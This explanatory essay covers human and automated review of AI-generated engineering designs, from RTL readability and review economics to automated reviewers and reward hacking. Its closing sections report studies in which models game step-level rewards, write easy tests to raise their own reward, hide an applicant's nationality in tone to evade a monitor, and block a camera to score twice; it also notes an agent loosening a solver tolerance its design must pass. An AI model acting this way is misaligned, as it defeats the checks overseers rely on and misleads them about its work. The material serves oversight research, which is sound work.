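A customer can refuse a finished layout unless it comes with a behavioural description and readable RTL. For agents such as Design Conductor, which already write RTL, this rule mainly adds the time people spend reading it. The rule would exclude a design from a system like Thompson's altogether, because the design's behaviour depends on effects that RTL can't express. It might also prevent some gains from optimising across module boundaries. But skipping levels doesn't always bring gains. Enlightenment-1 skipped them and needed far more gates than a 486.

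The system must also derive the layout from the documents. If it draws the layout first and writes plausible RTL afterwards, a reviewer may approve a design that nobody is going to build. For digital logic, an equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist shows whether the reviewed design matches the one to be built.

An engineer can try to recover the structure of a finished design by working out what each piece does. The design loses no efficiency, but the work is slow and may fail. Thompson needed several runs of an automatic search to analyze his 100 cells. Some cells had effects too small for the search to detect, so he also had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He learned which cells mattered but not how they distinguished the tones. Analyzing four million gates this way would need a great deal of automation.

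Recovery can be partial. If an engineer suspects that one region of Enlightenment-1 adds two numbers, they can write a short adder in Verilog and have software prove that the region computes the same thing. Reviewers can then read the adder instead of the region. Any region that doesn't match a simple description remains a concern.

One approach limits the software to choosing and connecting building blocks that people have reviewed and approved. Synthesis tools already work this way with the foundry's gate library. This approach rules out any design that needs a block outside the library, and people have to review the blocks first.

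Approved blocks can still form a bad design, as the crossing's two stage registers did when they read the same button. Each approval also holds only within certain limits, such as a voltage range and a maximum load. The search program has to stay within those limits, and the reviewer has to check that it did.

A design can include a part that nobody understands if a simple, readable monitor can disconnect it. At the crossing, that part could be the controller, and the reviewer would have to understand only the monitor, the relay and the wiring between them. The monitor requires extra hardware and protects people only from the dangers its designers thought of. For example, it would catch conflicting green lights but miss a controller that never lets anyone cross. A monitor that trips too easily would also leave the crossing flashing amber for much of the week.

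Processors designed by people commonly compare a predicted value with the real one when it arrives, and redo the work if the two differ. The learned processor in QiMeng-CPU-v2 lacks this protection. Cheng and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction can therefore produce a wrong result, so the predictor must never be wrong. Checking each prediction would take more logic and some time, but it would allow an imperfect predictor.

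The interface has to include every way one part can affect another. Thompson's unconnected cells appear to have affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply or stray fields. A similar circuit on a shared chip would need its own power supply, some distance from its neighbours and a specified temperature range, as well as a short list of approved wires.

**Machine-checked proofs.** Cheng and colleagues used a machine-checked proof to verify their predictor. The predictor may fail to give a value, which only adds time, but it must not give a wrong one. After training, an *SMT solver*, a tool like a SAT solver that can also handle things such as numbers, checks whether any input makes the predictor give a wrong value. If it finds one, the software trains the predictor on more examples and repeats the check until the proof succeeds.

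However, the proof does not cover the whole processor. The method starts with a simpler processor that runs one instruction at a time and adds the predictor to it. If the simpler processor adds two numbers incorrectly, even a perfect predictor will supply the incorrect sum. To rule this out, a team would have to prove that the simpler processor matches a formal specification of the instruction set. That would require people who can write formal specifications, reviewers who can read them, and enough computing power for the solver, and wide data paths would still be a problem.

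Proofs are the best replacement for missing levels in digital logic, because they don't require anyone to understand the circuit. People still have to read the specification, however, and a circuit like Thompson's has no clean logical description to prove anything about. Measurement, a physical model and a well-guarded interface suit analogue parts better.

### Explanations written afterwards

As a shortcut, a person can ask a language model to explain an unreadable netlist. The explanation may be clear but describe a different circuit.

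Suppose that, according to the model's explanation, the crossing's controller stores every button press until pedestrians get green. Most such controllers do, and the model's training data may include many descriptions of them. But this one ignores presses during the clearance interval. A reviewer who reads the explanation will approve a behaviour the controller doesn't have, and may feel more confident than they would without an explanation.

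Engineers therefore need to test the explanation against the actual netlist. In this case, they can turn the sentence into a formal property, and the proof tool will find the forgotten press. If the explanation covers a block's complete behaviour, they can write it as RTL and run an equivalence check.

Where proof isn't possible, an explanation should at least predict what happens when somebody interferes with the design. Thompson's wiring diagram predicts that holding an unconnected cell constant will make no difference. But when Thompson held one constant, the circuit almost stopped working, so the diagram did not fully explain the circuit. An explanation of the crossing's controller might predict which lamp will stay dark if a technician disconnects a particular wire.

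An explanation that matches the design on 90% of inputs can still mislead the reviewer, because the other 10% may include the fault the reviewer is looking for. The engineer also has to repeat the check whenever the netlist changes, because an explanation that is accurate for one version may be wrong for the next.

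## Choosing where and how often people review

Repeating every check whenever a design changes soon uses up the reviewers' time, so somebody has to decide which reviews are worth having.

### A placement rule

Let p be the chance that a design contains a serious fault and d the chance that a reviewer catches it. Fixing the fault now costs N, finding it later costs L, and the review costs r. Without a review, the expected cost of the fault is pL. With one, the team pays for the review, fixes the faults it catches and pays the later price for the rest: r + pdN + p(1 − d)L. The review pays for itself when it lowers the total, which means when

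p·d·(L − N) > r

Suppose p is 0.2, d is 0.6, L − N is $2 million and the review costs $20,000. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.6 × $2 million = $240,000, or twelve times the cost. These inputs don't have to be accurate, because the review would still break even if only 1.7% of designs had a fault, or if the reviewer caught only 5% of the faults.

All these quantities depend on where the review takes place. L − N is usually largest just before an expensive step such as tape-out, and d depends on which description of the design the reviewer has. A reviewer with only the crossing's parts list is very unlikely to find the supply wire that the controller and the monitor share, so a review at this stage is worth almost nothing for that fault.

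A second review is also less likely to find a fault. After the first review, the chance that a fault remains is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and an equally good second reviewer would save $96,000. If the second reviewer uses the same checklist and tends to miss the same faults, the saving is close to zero.

Similar reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often people should review. Suppose faults arise steadily and cost more to fix the longer they stay hidden. If a single review at the end would leave rework costing A, then n evenly spaced reviews reduce that to about A/n. If each review costs r, the reviews themselves add nr. The total is lowest when n = √(A/r). If A is $320,000 and r is $20,000, the best choice is four reviews, for a total of $160,000. Eight reviews would raise the total to $200,000.

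In real projects, engineering changes don't come at a steady rate. *Communication and uncertainty in concurrent engineering*, which models overlapping design tasks mathematically, concludes that the best meeting frequency follows the rate of changes and rises with uncertainty and with how much the tasks depend on each other. An AI agent can make a month's worth of changes overnight, so it makes more sense to schedule its reviews by the number of changes than by the calendar.

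### One specification and 100 candidates

Suppose an AI system produces 100 candidate designs from one specification, and the team will build one of them. Reviewing the specification costs $20,000, and a correction made before generation benefits all 100 candidates. Reviewing every candidate costs $2 million, which is more than it can save. Only faults in the design that the team builds cost money, and even a perfect reviewer would save an average of only $400,000 on that design.

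It is much cheaper to rank the candidates with software, review the best one, and move down the list until one passes. If faults are independent and the reviewer raises no false alarms, each candidate has an 88% chance of passing. The team then needs 1.14 reviews on average, at a cost of about $23,000, and the chance that the chosen design has a fault falls from 20% to 9%.

Faults are unlikely to be independent, though, because the candidates come from the same model and specification. The top candidate may also be riskier than the average one. If the software ranks crossing controllers by how little they delay traffic, a controller that ignores some button presses will rank highly because of its fault.

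Reviewing designs one at a time can also avoid wasted reviews. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models the choice between testing designs together and testing them in turn. Parallel testing is faster but takes more tests, because the team can't use what it learns from one test in the next. At the crossing, if the first review shows that the agent misread the button requirement, an engineer can correct the wording and regenerate the other 99 designs before anyone opens them.

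### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares amounts of money, but some faults injure people. A company can put a price on injuries and add it to L, but it may count only the compensation it expects to pay, while the pedestrian bears the rest of the harm. It is safer to set limits on such dangers that the design must meet, whatever the result of the calculation. The law also requires some reviews regardless of how much they are expected to save.

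A review just before an irreversible step can be worthwhile even if the expected-value rule puts it slightly below break-even. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $200 million as equal to a certain loss of $2 million, although only the larger loss might bankrupt a small firm. Once the concrete has set or the masks have been made, the team also loses the chance to wait and learn more.

Nobody knows p for a new AI system, and few teams have measured d for their own reviewers. But a team only has to judge whether p could plausibly exceed the break-even figure of 1.7%. Yang and colleagues measured failure rates far above that for security faults in AI-written hardware code.

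### Four ways to place reviews

In practice, teams and researchers place reviews by broader principles.

| Principle | What makes work stop for a person | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stage gates | The end of a stage, in every project | Long use and mathematical models |
| Risk tiers | A task's classification as risky | Calculations from assumed figures |
| Stages that people always keep | A step that only a person can properly perform | Conceptual argument |
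| Periodic interruption | A set amount of progress, or a visible problem | Worked design examples |

The NASA and US defence reviews are fixed gates. A fixed gate can catch a fault in a part that everyone considered safe, because nobody has to recognise the risk beforehand, but it can cost nearly as much for a routine design as for a novel one. *Optimal Timing of Reviews in Concurrent Design for Manufacturability* models progress reviews during product design and finds that frequent reviews let manufacturing planning start earlier and let the team discover flaws soon after introducing them. This supports having several gates instead of one at the end, though the result comes from a model. The long use of gates shows that large projects can work with them, but not that the gates are in the best places.

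### Tiers set by risk

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight for AI agents that write software in regulated industries such as banking. Fixed rules classify each task by whether it affects a function that the regulator wants people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the company can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is.

| Tier | Main triggers | What people do |
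|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code affects a regulated function, such as credit approval | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then authorise the release |
| 2 | The code affects customers directly, or affects them indirectly and either uses personal data or is irreversible | Approve the release after the agent has written and tested the code |
| 3 | None of the rules for a higher tier applies | Monitor the released code and handle exceptions |

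The rules also raise the tier when the classification is uncertain or a regulated function depends on the code. Every tier keeps test results and security scans. Tier 1 also records who reviewed the work, what they changed and why they approved it.

A type of task can move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance staff. A security incident or a change in the regulations moves it to a higher tier immediately. Twenty releases is a small sample. If one release in seven had a fault, there would still be nearly a 5% chance of 20 clean ones in a row, and a release with a fault that nobody has noticed also counts as clean.

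Kang claims that increasing any risk can never lower a task's tier, but the published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The algorithm assigns internal code that feeds directly into credit approval to Tier 1. If the same code is also customer-facing, the algorithm reaches the customer rule first and stops at Tier 2. The check for uncertain classification also comes after the customer rules. Moving both checks to the front would fix this.

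Nobody has tested the framework in use. Kang estimates that it would preserve 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a central figure of 91%. The central figure is a weighted average based on Kang's assumptions that 70% of tasks would run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%. The estimate includes no data on how many faults the tiers would catch or miss.

Engineers would have to change the triggers. In the published algorithm, an irreversible task that is purely internal can end up in Tier 3. Cutting a steel mould is both irreversible and internal, but a team would want a person to approve it. Assigning the right tier also depends on recognising the risk in advance. The crossing's shared supply wire looked like a minor change to save cable, so it would probably have gone to the lowest tier. Kang acknowledges that confident but wrong information can put a task in the wrong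 tier.

Even so, the basic idea agrees with the placement rule, since both put reviewers where a missed fault would have the worst consequences. A fixed gate before every irreversible step would protect against the worst classification mistakes.

### Stages that people always keep

In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue that some steps should stay with people however capable AI becomes. They call these steps *non-delegable junctures*. A step qualifies if people set the standard for doing it well and handing the step to AI would destroy that standard.

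They developed the idea for qualitative content analysis, a research method that sorts material such as interviews into categories. They identify three junctures:

- A person with expertise in the subject decides which concepts are relevant to the study.
- A person accepts, changes or rejects each category that an AI agent proposes.
- People discuss the finished categories with the study's subjects, other researchers or others with a stake in it.

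The proposed software enforces these steps. The agent can't consult the subject knowledge until a human author has given it a version stamp, and the agent can't change it. One agent helps develop the categories and a separate agent applies them, but only after someone has documented the discussion with other people. Lehle and Kaesmayr prefer enforcing the steps in software to having someone watch the agent, because people watch less carefully as a system becomes more reliable.

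They report no trial and say that other fields need their own analysis. In engineering, the idea seems to suit validation better than verification. Validation can involve deciding how long pedestrians may wait so that traffic can flow. That means weighing some people's interests against others', and an AI system has no standing to settle that for them. Verification can involve an equivalence check, which has a logical standard that doesn't depend on who applies it, and software does this better than people.

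Software can require a person's approval before it continues, but it can't ensure that the person thought about the decision. The quality of the review still depends on the reviewer's attention.

### Interrupting an optimiser

Ha and Carstensen (2023), in *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, let an engineer step in while software is still working out a shape. *Topology optimisation* divides a space into small elements and decides which should contain material. Their program minimises *compliance*, a measure of how much the structure gives under load:

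minimise c = UᵀKU, subject to KU = F and a fixed amount of material

Here K, U and F are the stiffness, movements and forces of finite-element analysis.

The program runs for 50 iterations, which is usually enough for a recognisable shape to appear, and then pauses. The engineer can draw an ellipse around a doubtful area and set a larger minimum thickness there. The program then solves the problem again and may thicken the part, merge it with a neighbour or remove it. In Ha and Carstensen's paper, the program starts again from evenly spread material, although Chandler's *Integrating humans with AI in structural design* describes it as resuming after the pause. Ha and Carstensen had tried resuming, but by the time the shape was clear enough to judge, the optimiser had usually settled near one solution and couldn't move away from it.

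The method was tested on standard problems: a simply supported beam, several cantilevers (beams fixed at one end), an L-shaped bracket and a three-dimensional cantilever. In the buckling test, the engineer enlarged the member under compression in a short cantilever.

| Method | Compliance (lower is stiffer) | Buckling load factor (higher is better) | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, for stiffness only | 11.08 | 0.004 | Not given |
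| With the engineer's change | 18.86 | 0.01 | 20 minutes |
| Automatic, for buckling | 11.32 | 0.02 | 420 minutes |

The engineer's change at least doubled the buckling load but made the structure 70% more compliant. The seven-hour automatic method did better on both measures. Carstensen told Chandler that the team isn't trying to replace it, and suggests the engineer-guided method for small firms or for repairs in a disaster area, where computing power is limited.

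The bracket result is less clear. Ha and Carstensen report in the text that enlarging a rounded corner cut the stress by 10.8%, but the peak values printed with the drawings fall from 1.48 to 1.11, a 25% drop. They also warn that poor input can make a design worse and that the right area is hard to find in a complex shape. They recommend showing the engineer the stresses or the buckling pattern at the pause. That advice applies to any checkpoint, because a reviewer who sees only the shape has to guess how it will fail.

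In the later paper *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the guessing by training a neural network to suggest the area to change. On an L-shaped bracket, the user spent 15 seconds adjusting the suggestion, then tripled the minimum thickness there. The buckling load rose by 39%, and the whole process took 344 seconds instead of 329. The network learned from 76,806 examples in which a program had marked the longest member, so it predicts what that rule would select, not what engineers would choose. Ha and colleagues leave comparative studies to future work.

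*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes language agents that work through a shape at increasing resolution. The process stops at each resolution so that a reviewer can give feedback or release the design. The study leaves human usability to a future trial.

A controlled study in the MIT thesis *Integrating Design and Optimization Tools* gives some support for this kind of interaction. Designers worked on trusses with three tools that combined manual design and optimisation to different degrees. After a quarter of the time, half the designers using the fully integrated tool had a better design than three-quarters of the others ever produced. However, the study didn't test whether pausing for review catches faults.

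### Early interruption in software teams

Software teams already have to supervise agents that produce work faster than people can read it. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) draws on interviews with five practitioners and a survey of 50 graduates of one computer science department.

One interviewee, a software architect, said that reviewing AI-generated code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. His team watches the agent step by step and interrupts when it goes in the wrong direction. Other agents check for drift from the plan. He estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification.

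Another interviewee described how AI-generated changes built up over several months without enough review. By the time the architectural problems became visible, the team had to throw away a substantial feature and rewrite it. He thought they might have noticed the problems earlier if they had produced less code.

Stolze and Strässle call this arrangement *layered supervision*. Written plans and conventions guide the agent, automatic checks reject some of its mistakes, and people judge what the plans and checks can't settle. But the advice to interrupt early comes mainly from one person, whose team has a modern and consistent codebase. The study did not measure fault rates, and one interviewee is also a co-author.

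Software is only an analogue for physical engineering. A team can usually run half-finished code and undo a bad release, though not always the harm it caused. In chip design, a reviewer may not be able to tell from half a layout whether the chip will meet timing, and nobody can undo a tape-out. Interrupting early could therefore save more in hardware, but the reviewer may have less evidence for judging the design.

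### The case against many checkpoints

Each checkpoint adds delay. Design Conductor took 12 hours to produce a processor layout, so three reviews of two days each would take twelve times as long as the design work. Delay also changes the result of the placement rule. If each day of delay costs $75,000 and the review takes three days, r rises from $20,000 to $245,000, and the example review is no longer worth its cost.

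A well-timed review can save time by preventing rework or letting another team start sooner. A team can also let the agent continue while the reviewer reads, as long as nothing irreversible happens and the team will discard the new work if the reviewer rejects the work under review. Computing time is often cheap enough for this. However, such a review is no longer strictly a checkpoint, because the agent doesn't wait for approval, and the team may be reluctant to discard a finished design.

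Reviews may also become shallower as they become more frequent. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend ten on each of four reviews but only two on each of twenty. If it takes five hours to trace the crossing's wiring properly, the reviewer won't find the shared wire in any of the twenty. Tired reviewers may start to approve designs by habit.

Kang would have reviewers concentrate on the riskiest work. That helps, but combining twenty reviews into four just makes each review longer unless the amount of material also shrinks. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees turns every recurring rule into an automatic check, which leaves people more time for what software can't check.

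The hardest objection to answer is that an early approval can freeze a design before anyone knows its physical consequences. One of BLOOM's early designs did more work per clock tick but needed a much slower clock. A team that froze the structure before discovering this would have committed to a slower processor. Extra checkpoints would make this problem worse if each one fixed more of the design.

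However, an early review can approve only part of the design. The reviewer can ask for a rough layout or load calculation along with the structure, approve the parts other people need to rely on, and leave dimensions and wiring open. The approval can also state what would reopen it. For the crossing, the reviewer could approve the two separate boards on condition that no single broken wire disables both. If a wiring drawing broke this condition, the design would go back for review, and the team would have to repeat every check the change affects. This is manageable while the crossing exists only as drawings, so the condition needs checking before anyone orders the cabinet.

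## Automated reviewers between the human checkpoints

At two days per review, one person would need about nine years to review 1,000 candidate designs. An *automated reviewer*, which is software that scores or rejects designs in place of a human, therefore handles nearly all of them, and people see only the few ranked highest. How much to trust an automated reviewer depends on how it evaluates designs.

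Deterministic checks, such as design-rule checks and equivalence checks, apply a fixed rule and give the same answer every time. *ChipSeek* (2025), a method for training a language model to write Verilog, runs such checks in order. The code has to compile, then convert to a netlist, then pass every test case. The software compares the design's power, delay and area with those of a reference design only after the code passes these checks, so a circuit's small size and speed can't make up for wrong output.

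A score combines several qualities into one number. People can write the formula, as Google did with AlphaChip's proxy cost, or train a model on examples of good and bad work. Unlike a series of pass-or-fail checks, a score lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another.

A language-model critic reads the design and lists its objections. It can flag a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also report a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and it may give a different answer when run again on the same design.

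### The AI Engineer

The most ambitious claim for an automated reviewer so far comes from Zhejiang University. In August 2026, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, described a system called The AI Engineer, in which a language model operates conventional engineering software. They used it to design the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The work has four phases:

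1. The language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the relevant rules into a structured specification.
2. Optimisation software works out where the steel should go, scales the shape up to 20 megawatts, and adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses to save weight. Simulations test the result in wind and waves.
3. The system produces drawings and a design report.
4. The Automated Reviewer scores the candidate.

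The second phase has firm limits, such as a maximum average platform tilt of 5 degrees in operation and a maximum allowed stress for each member. When a candidate breaks a limit or a simulation fails, the system chooses a correction from a fixed list and tries again. If a calculation doesn't converge, one possible correction is to relax the solver's tolerance. Engineers do this too, but here it lets the agent loosen a check that its own design has to pass, so a human reviewer should see every such change. The system lets experts inspect the work between phases but doesn't require them to.

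The Automated Reviewer gives each candidate five marks out of 100 and combines them:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × unit cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

To pass, a candidate needs a total of at least 85 and no mark below 60. The team set the scoring curves using 11 real floating wind projects. Scoring takes two to five minutes per candidate and needs no new simulation.

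The team submitted the best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society (CCS), an independent body that checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. CCS asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team replied with further analyses and design revisions, and CCS then granted *approval in principle*. This means the concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules, but the detailed design still needs its own approval.

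Yu and colleagues compare the foundation with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 people developed over two years. The new design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt against TuQiang's 278, which saves 450 tonnes in all. Steel use per megawatt and estimated cost per kilowatt are both 8.1% lower. Nobody has built the new foundation, and the system doesn't yet produce welding or lifting plans, so detailed design could add some of the steel back. The authors also include TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation, so the team already knew very well the design it was trying to beat.

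Even so, an outside body examined a full set of drawings and calculations for a largely automated design and accepted the concept. That is much stronger evidence than most AI design systems have.

### Does the score predict a regulator's judgement?

Yu and colleagues go further and, on weak evidence, call the pass mark a "faithful predictor" of professional regulatory judgement. They say the system can therefore rely on the score to screen thousands of new candidates.

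The team submitted only one candidate to CCS, which approved it. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 5%. No low-scoring candidate went to CCS, so nobody knows whether one would have failed. The team also revised the design during the review, so the version that CCS approved differed slightly from the one that scored 91.

The pass mark is set at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten of those approved projects score below it. It may be a sensible way to find competitive designs, but it is a poor way to separate designs a regulator would accept from those it would reject.

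The formula also measures the wrong things for that purpose. Steel and cost make up 55% of the score, while CCS asked about stability, strength, fatigue and moorings. Of these, only fatigue is scored separately. A candidate with 100 for capacity, steel and cost and 60 for construction and fatigue would score 88 and pass. The firm limits in the second phase probably did more to secure the approval than the score.

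Yu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.717 between the Automated Reviewer's scores and "regulatory" scores for the reference projects, with an average difference of 3.9 points. The team, not a regulator, produced the regulatory scores by applying published rules from DNV, another classification society. The three DNV documents cover loads and site conditions, stability and watertightness, and the combined analysis of floating turbines, so it's unclear how the team could use them to score unit cost. The comparison also uses the same projects that the team used to set the scoring curves, which tends to make the agreement look stronger than it is. If the correlation is based on 11 projects, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

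Yu and colleagues also say that 89% of projects show "high agreement", meaning that both scores are at least 60 and differ by no more than 15 points. They give no count, and no whole number of projects out of 11 is 89% (nine is 82% and ten is 91%). The result could be eight out of nine if the team left out two projects, or 49 out of 55 if it counted the five marks for each project separately, in which case the figure would describe marks rather than projects.

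Even a close match between total scores would be a limited test. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make this point about scientific papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Two reviewers can reach the same verdict while finding entirely different problems, and human verdicts are themselves unreliable. When a large AI conference sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. It would be more useful to know which faults an automated design reviewer finds.

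### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Screening thousands of candidates also creates a statistical problem, even if the score is reasonably good. Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true quality plus an error, and the errors have the same spread. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Since quality and error contribute equally to the spread, on average half of any high score is error, and the winner's true quality is only about 2.3.

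| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winner is still far better than an average candidate, so ranking is worthwhile. But its score overstates its quality, and more so as the number of candidates grows. Ranking by an error-free score would have selected a design with a quality of 3.2.

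The error can also be systematic. The AI Engineer's formula gives a candidate the same score every time, so if the score is too high because the formula leaves something out, repeating the calculation won't reveal the error. The team has to assess the winner with a method that wasn't used to choose it, as CCS did.

Some faults raise the score directly, and they do more damage. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 candidates have a fault that adds 5 to their score, like the crossing controller that ranks highly because it ignores button presses. The best of these ten will score about 7.2 on average, against 4.6 for the best of the others, so a faulty design will almost always win. Its quality averages only 1.1, before counting the harm from the fault. A human reviewer who receives only the winner should therefore find out why it scored so well before relying on the score.

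### Shared blind spots

Adding more automated reviewers seems an obvious remedy. If three reviewers each catch 60% of faults independently, they all miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. But suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all three. To catch 60% overall, each reviewer has to find two-thirds of the visible faults. The share that all three miss is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)³ ≈ 13%

The shared blind spot doubles the share of flaws that all three reviewers miss, although each reviewer is just as good individually. Doubling the number of reviewers to six would cut that share to 0.4% if the reviewers erred independently, but only to just over 10% with the shared blind spot.

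Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers and from three AI systems. Criticisms overlapped 21% of the time between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two human reviewers.

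The best AI reviewer, which used GPT-5.2, scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer raised. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, often because they lacked information about a subfield's conventions or missed material spread across several files. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could therefore help a good deal, but adding a second and third would probably help less.

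These were research papers, not engineering designs. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which may have pushed the reviewers towards the same prominent problems. Overlap in what reviewers find is only indirect evidence about what they all miss.

Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they read the same document. Three unrelated models given only the netlist of the crossing's cabinet will all miss the shared supply wire. Giving one of them the wiring drawing would help more than adding a fourth model.

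### An agent that reviews its own proposal

Author and reviewer overlap most when an agent checks its own work. Verkor's Design Conductor, which produced a processor layout from a 219-word specification, does this before it writes any code. Krishna and colleagues print part of a review in which one of the system's subagents assesses its plan for the multiplier.

The review lists seven situations, including two multiplications in a row, an addition that needs the result of a multiplication, and a branch during a multiplication. It traces the first situation, a single multiplication, through the processor one clock cycle at a time. It reports no critical issues, two major concerns and three minor ones, makes five recommendations, and concludes "approve with minor concerns".

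The published part stops before the concerns, so outsiders can't judge whether they were important or what the agent did about them. A human reader would want to know why a design with two major concerns was approved with "minor" ones. The trace also assumes that the pipeline starts empty and that the processor never waits for memory, and someone should check whether the finished processor meets those conditions. The review calls its method manual and painstaking, but a language model can write that whether or not the work was careful. The trace is better evidence because an engineer can check it line by line.

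The review was about the multiplier, and Verkor doesn't say whether any review covered the jump logic that testing later showed to be faulty, so the fault doesn't show that the review was poor. The published design proposal correctly calls for discarding the instruction after a jump, so the mistake may have arisen when the agent turned the plan into code.

This kind of self-review takes little effort and gives a human reviewer a useful list of situations to start from. An engineer can read the seven items in a minute and add to them. But self-review, like tests that an agent writes for its own design, may miss a misreading of the specification.

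### When a verdict becomes a training signal

Ranking only selects among existing designs. In reinforcement learning, the reviewer's scores also change the system that produces the designs, because training makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. If a trick raises the score without improving the design, the system can learn to use it routinely, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

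One proposed remedy is *process-based supervision*, which scores each step of the work and not only the result. This tells the system where it went wrong, and a reviewer may be able to judge a small step more easily than a complete design. Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues (2026), in *StepPRM-RTL*, applied it to chip code at IBM. They split finished designs into steps, each with a reason and a change to the code. A two-bit counter, for instance, takes five steps:

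1. Declare the inputs and outputs.
2. Add a block that responds to the clock and the reset.
3. Set the counter to zero on reset.
4. Add one on each clock tick.
5. Close the module.

They then trained a model to prefer the original steps over deliberately damaged or lower-quality ones. Unfinished code usually can't run, so they also trained it on how closely the partial design resembled the finished reference.

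With these step scores, the code generator solved 85.7% of Verilog problems at the first attempt, compared with 78.1% without them. In VHDL, another hardware language, it solved 78.6% with the scores and 70.9% without. The test problems were separate from the training data, so the improvement is probably real. However, resemblance to a reference is a risky guide to correctness. A counter that wrongly resets at 10 instead of 9 differs from the correct version by one number, while a correct design with a different structure may look quite unlike the reference.

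Scoring each step can also give models new ways to game the reward. *ScalePRM* (2025), a study of learned reviewers for step-by-step reasoning, describes models that were rewarded partly on the average score of their steps and learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps, because each easy step counted as correct. Under a different formula, they put everything into a single step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that a system rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that step scoring also requires more labeling, since a person or an automated system has to mark every step as right or wrong, while outcome-based training needs only one label at the end.

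### Training without rewards from later stages

Even when each step is scored, the system can learn to use one stage to make the next stage's check easier to pass, because ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for the crossing's controller and then designs the controller. The reviewer checks that each test is correct but can't tell whether the tests cover enough cases, so it gives both thorough and easy tests 0.9. The controller then gets 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the agent gets 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones. It learns to write easy tests even though the reviewer scored every step.

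Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

- Ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

In the example, both sets of tests now earn 0.9. The agent gains nothing by making the tests easier, even though the reviewer still can't tell the two sets apart. If the reviewer can recognise thorough tests and gives them more credit, the agent will learn to write them.

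The team at Google DeepMind tried this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for programming problems and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but overly simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Compared with ordinary training, MONA lowered the measured reward but improved the code. Both methods used the same step scores, so process-based supervision alone had not prevented the problem.

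In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't catch this. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

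The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original team's released results for a neural-network version of the game. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

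That version of MONA had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned one, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and thinks it was undertrained. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how well a learned overseer can work.

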